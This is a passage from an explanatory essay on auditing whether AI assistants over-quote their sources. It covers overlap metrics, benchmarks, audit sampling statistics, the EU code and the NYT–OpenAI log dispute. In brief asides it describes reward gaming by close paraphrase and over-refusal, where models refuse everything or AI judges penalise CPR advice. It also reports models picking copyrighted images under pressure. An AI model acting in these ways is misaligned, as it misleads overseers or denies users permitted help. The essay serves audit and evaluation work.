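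The formula can still favor close paraphrase. A model could retell the whole ferry report in its original order without matching more than seven words in a row. Staying that close to the source might raise its support score to 0.98, so it would earn a higher reward than the answer in new words. The reward therefore needs a separate score for how closely the answer follows the source's structure, perhaps using one of the overlap measures an auditor would use.

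The formula also covers only one answer, but the draft norm limits quotation over a whole conversation. A program could keep a running total and, before each answer, give the model the number of words it may still quote from each source.

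## How compliance could be audited

If a program counts quoted words during a conversation, an outsider could also check its figures. But word counts measure only part of the draft norm, which also covers crediting sources, quoting accurately and ordering material to suit the question. An auditor therefore needs several measures, a set of test requests and some real answers.

### Measuring the ferry answers

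The simplest measure is the longest run of words that an answer shares with its source. An auditor can also count the copied words and divide the total by the length of the answer or the source. As in the first section, a word counts as copied if it belongs to a shared run of five or more words.

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, devised two measures for news summaries that need no minimum run. Their program reads the summary from the start. At each word, it finds the longest run beginning there that also appears in the article, records that run as a fragment, and continues from the word after it. It skips words that the article doesn't contain. If *f* is the number of words in a fragment and *n* is the number in the whole summary:

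coverage = Σ *f* / *n*

density = Σ *f*² / *n*

If a ten-word summary copies one three-word fragment and one four-word fragment from its source, its coverage is (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. Density squares the length of each fragment, so one copied sentence raises it far more than the same number of scattered copied words.

Counting by hand is error-prone. In a recount of the ferry example, the report has 92 words, not the 100 listed in the first section's table. The close paraphrase copies 50 words instead of 54, and its longest copied run is 11 words instead of 14. The table below uses the new counts, which ignore capitals and punctuation.

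| Answer | Longest run | Share of answer copied | Share of source copied | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 92 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 92.0 |
| Own words with one quotation | 12 | 26% | 13% | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Close paraphrase | 11 | 56% | 54% | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| Bare facts | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0.62 | 1.1 |

Coverage is a poor guide here. The bare answer scores 0.62 because words such as "the", "a" and "causeway" count as fragments. The longest run is also misleading because it makes the properly marked quotation look slightly worse than the close paraphrase.

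Density ranks those two correctly, but most of the quoted answer's density of 3.7 comes from Maren Oakes's remark. Without that marked quotation, the answer's density is only 0.9, while the close paraphrase stays at 5.1. An auditor should therefore count marked quotations separately and measure density on the remaining text.

### What the counts miss and what they wrongly flag

Suppose an assistant begins its answer, "Sailings from Harlow Bay stop in early March because the council, by seven votes to four, has withdrawn funding." This restates the newspaper's first sentence, but the longest run of words the two share is one word. An assistant could retell the whole article this way and score well on every measure in the table.

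To catch close paraphrase, an auditor can list the source's facts and find the longest series that the answer gives in the original order. Of the ferry report's eleven or so facts, the close paraphrase keeps ten in order and the bare answer keeps five. Order alone proves little, because the bare answer's five facts also follow the newspaper's sequence. It is a warning sign when an answer keeps nearly all the facts in nearly the same order.

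The counts also flag harmless text. The job title "Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs" and the stock phrase "did not immediately respond to a request for comment" are each nine words long, which exceeds the draft norm's eight-word threshold. *PeerSum* (2022) notes that a single long technical term can raise density in the same way.

Some overlap occurs even when nothing was copied from the source. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found 58 exact sentence matches in human-written reviews, even though each author's reviews covered different topics. An auditor can estimate how often this happens by comparing the assistant's answers with similar articles it never fetched.

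An audit's result can depend more on the threshold for counting copied text than on the assistant's behaviour. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations shared at least 16 words with the suing publishers' news content, but only 24 responses met a higher threshold. The first figure is about 2,500 times the second, so an auditor should choose the threshold before seeing the results and also report results at several others.

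### Copied plots

For fiction, an auditor also has to look for copied events and characters. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested for both this and literal copying, using text that models had memorised. In the literal test, they gave a model 200 words of a novel and compared its continuation with the novel's next 50 words. They used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. They counted a continuation as a copy if it scored above 0.8.

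In the other test, the model had to write an original story from a given opening. GPT-4 had already listed 20 events from a study guide's summary of each novel, and a smaller model checked which of them appeared in the new story. More than five matches counted as event copying. A separate program looked for the names of characters the prompt hadn't mentioned. The agreement score with human annotators was 0.96 out of 1 for characters, but only 0.76 for events.

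Literal copying sometimes fell when non-literal copying did not. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, literal copying fell and non-literal copying rose, so an auditor who counted only copied words would have recorded an improvement. MemFree, which blocks copied sequences while the model writes, reduced literal copying but not non-literal copying.

*CopyShield* (2026), a later benchmark, found that an automatic score for similarity of meaning couldn't distinguish a harmless summary from a detailed retelling of the plot. Two language-technology specialists and a law student rated the outputs instead. Their ratings also showed that the AI judge gave partial credit to rambling, repetitive answers because they seemed relevant.

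Counting shared events works badly for news, because a good answer about the ferry has to repeat facts the newspaper reported. A high score on either kind of text also doesn't establish infringement. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that benchmark results should prompt a company to reduce copying, but that they can't settle legal questions such as fair use.

### Four separate checks

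An auditor should check the accuracy, length and attribution of quotations separately, because good results on one measure could hide bad results on another in a single average.

| Question | What a program can do | What needs a person or a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the answer copy too much? | Count shared words and apply the limit | Recognise close paraphrase and decide whether an exception applies |
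| Did it mark and credit the copied words? | Find long unmarked runs and look for the source's name | Decide whether the right speaker gets the credit |
| Do the quotation marks enclose the source's real words? | Search the saved page for each quotation | Decide whether an omission changes the meaning |
| Does the answer replace the source? | Count clicks, if the company shares them | Estimate what the reader would still need from the source |

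Checking quoted words is the easiest of these tasks if the company has saved the page. Zhang and colleagues used a program to do this in their clinical test.

Whether an answer replaces a visit to the source is the hardest thing to judge. A person can count how many of the eleven ferry facts an answer supplies, but even five may satisfy some readers. A judge's estimate is only a rough substitute for a randomised experiment that measures readers' visits.

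Model judges make large audits affordable, but they can apply a rule too literally. In *SpecEval*, AI judges penalised models for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for generic advice and a disclaimer. A model judge checking for copied text could similarly penalise an assistant for quoting a safety warning.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's sensible way of testing its automated graders. For each test request, the company writes sample answers, has people label them as compliant or not, and checks whether the grader agrees. An auditor could do this with the four ferry answers before using a grader on thousands of real ones.

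### Choosing the requests

A reasonable audit might use 150 requests, 15 for each of ten kinds of source, including news, opinion columns, novels, lyrics, statutes, medicine leaflets, code and licensed articles.

About half of the requests should call for exact or lengthy text that the norm allows, such as a section of a housing act or an article the user has pasted in. Otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Xu and colleagues, in their test with images of text, gave a model one point for each explicit refusal and none for any other response. That scoring makes sense for a request to copy a whole novel, but the auditor should reverse it for the housing act.

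The wording of a request can also change the result. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had eleven models choose pictures for web pages, merchandise and investor presentations. Every task could be done with a public-domain picture. The study worded each request in four ways: neutrally, with a reminder to respect copyright, with time pressure, and with time pressure plus an assurance that licences didn't matter. The last two wordings made models with downloadable weights choose copyrighted pictures more often.

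People without legal training also did the tasks. People and models did about equally badly on the neutral requests, but after the reminder the models still chose copyrighted pictures substantially more often than people did. An audit of text could borrow the four wordings and the human comparison, perhaps with journalists answering some of the requests.

Some of the 150 requests should be whole conversations. A user might ask for an article one sentence at a time over ten turns. Another might accept a refusal and then claim to be a reviewer. The auditor should add up the quoted words across all turns, as in the draft norm.

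The auditor also has to keep every prompt and answer, because without the prompts nobody can tell whether an ordinary user would have received the same text. OpenAI and The New York Times have argued over an exhibit in the newspaper's complaint that showed ChatGPT copying its articles. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it. An auditor could publish half of the prompts with the results and keep the rest private, so that companies can't train their models on the whole test.

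### What zero violations in 3,000 answers shows

If the auditor tries 150 requests in four wordings and runs each version five times, the assistant produces 3,000 answers. Suppose none breaks the norm. If *p* is the true rate of violations and the answers are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly one in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of answers is a quick way to get this figure.

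That is weaker than it sounds, because an assistant that gave 100 million such answers a day could still break the norm almost 100,000 times.

The answers aren't fully independent either, since 20 of them come from each request. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per request and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 answers count as about 286 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1%. If all 20 answers to a request always agree, the sample counts as only 150, and the limit is 2%. Adding new requests would therefore improve the audit more than rerunning the same ones.

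If the checking program wrongly flags 1% of good answers, the auditor can expect about 30 false alarms in 3,000 answers. With a true violation rate of 0.1%, only about three flagged answers would be real violations, so a person has to read every flagged answer. If the program misses 30% of violations, the upper limit the auditor can put on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.14%.

If an auditor finds 12 violations among 3,000 independent answers, the estimated violation rate is 0.4%, with a plausible range of about 0.2% to 0.7%. To reliably detect a drop from 2% to 1% between two versions of a model, the auditor would need about 2,300 independent answers from each.

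These rates apply to the test requests, which the auditor chose because they were difficult. The auditor needs a large random sample of real conversations to learn what happens to ordinary users. At the rate that OpenAI's expert found, 24 reproductions in 20 million conversations, a sample of 3,000 would have less than a 0.4% chance of including one. The auditor could save effort by reading a larger share of the conversations in which the assistant fetched a page or a program found a long match, then weighting the results to represent all traffic.

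### Audits so far

*SpecEval* tested 16 models from six companies with 2,360 prompts, based on published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its main test uses a company's own model to judge that company's answers, on the principle that they should at least pass by that model's judgment. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The models are now old, with the newest from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research system.

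The project's list of behaviours includes respect for creators, but it tested each rule with only 20 prompts. Even a perfect score on 20 independent prompts would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 14%. The researchers also chose prompts with a range of scores to draw out both good and bad answers, so the results don't estimate how often models break the rules in everyday use.

OpenAI published its first test prompts with the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The fuller set that Guo and Wolfe released in March 2026 has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passes if its median grade is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

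Those percentages cover the whole Spec, so they are of little use to a publisher who wants to know about copying. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and they list tool use, longer conversations and adversarial prompts as areas for expansion. But outsiders can run the tests themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* explains how to select individual sections or clauses, and a researcher could add prompts that include fetched pages.

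Companies could report results on copying in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that each card report a test for every behaviour in the company's published rules, or explain why there isn't one. He also wants companies to publish results from real use after release. But he warns that pressure to report good scores could push companies to write vaguer rules. OpenAI's instruction to respect creators is already vague enough to be hard to score.

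### The EU code

Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Its copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing outputs. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms, name a contact for copyright owners, and handle complaints within a reasonable time.

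COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, notes that the final version dropped a measure aimed at memorisation within the model. That shifts the emphasis to outputs, which outsiders can test more easily. But the safeguards concern outputs that reproduce "training content". A news story that an assistant fetches today isn't training content for a model finished months ago, so the measure doesn't seem to cover copying from it, although ordinary copyright law still does.

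The chapter also sets no word limit, test or maximum rate, and it doesn't require companies to publish how often their models copy. An auditor could check whether a company has a complaints address, but would need a separate standard to decide whether its safeguards work. If the company shared copyright owners' complaints, the auditor could use them to find real cases that a fixed set of requests might miss.

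### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The best evidence about real use is in conversations that people expected to be private. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* reports that the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The parties then disputed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' work, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he thought Wang had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

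OpenAI removed or masked personal details and restricted what the publishers' experts could copy. These protections are useful, but a conversation about someone's illness or divorce may identify them even without a name.

The sample also excludes business and education accounts and products built on OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), which describes it as a random selection from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample ends only weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature, so it is weak evidence of how the assistant now treats fetched pages. In an October 2026 brief, OpenAI was still relying on the 24 reproductions, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

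Filters that block copied text also complicate the figures. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million outputs from before it began blocking copied books and articles. An auditor should test the product with its filter, because that is what users get, and without it, because other companies may build on the same model without using the filter.

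The publishers later asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegation that OpenAI deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content. OpenAI, in turn, says the plaintiffs withdrew an important study after their lawyers had failed to disclose that they had funded it. However the court rules on the publishers' allegation, neither side is well placed to audit the other.

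### Who could do it

An AI company can use its logs and the fetched pages to check every answer, but it has a reason to choose thresholds that make its results look good. A publisher can easily test whether an assistant copies its own articles, though it sees only the answers to its own questions. University researchers have less at stake, but they usually can't see real conversations.

An independent auditor could combine some of these advantages by writing the checking program and running it on the company's computers. The auditor would take away only the counts and the passages that match a source, not the user's side of the conversation. The auditor would have to choose the sample and control the search, because the court rejected a search run by OpenAI. A regulator or a court could appoint the auditor, and the company could pay a fixed fee whatever the result.

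The company could protect privacy further by measuring each answer as soon as the assistant writes it, then keeping the numbers and deleting the text on its usual schedule. But nobody could later recheck a deleted answer with a better measure, or prove that the original count was right. To allow some checking, the company could keep a small random sample of full conversations for a few months from users who agree. These users may use the assistant differently from those who don't agree, so the auditor should compare the stored counts for both groups.
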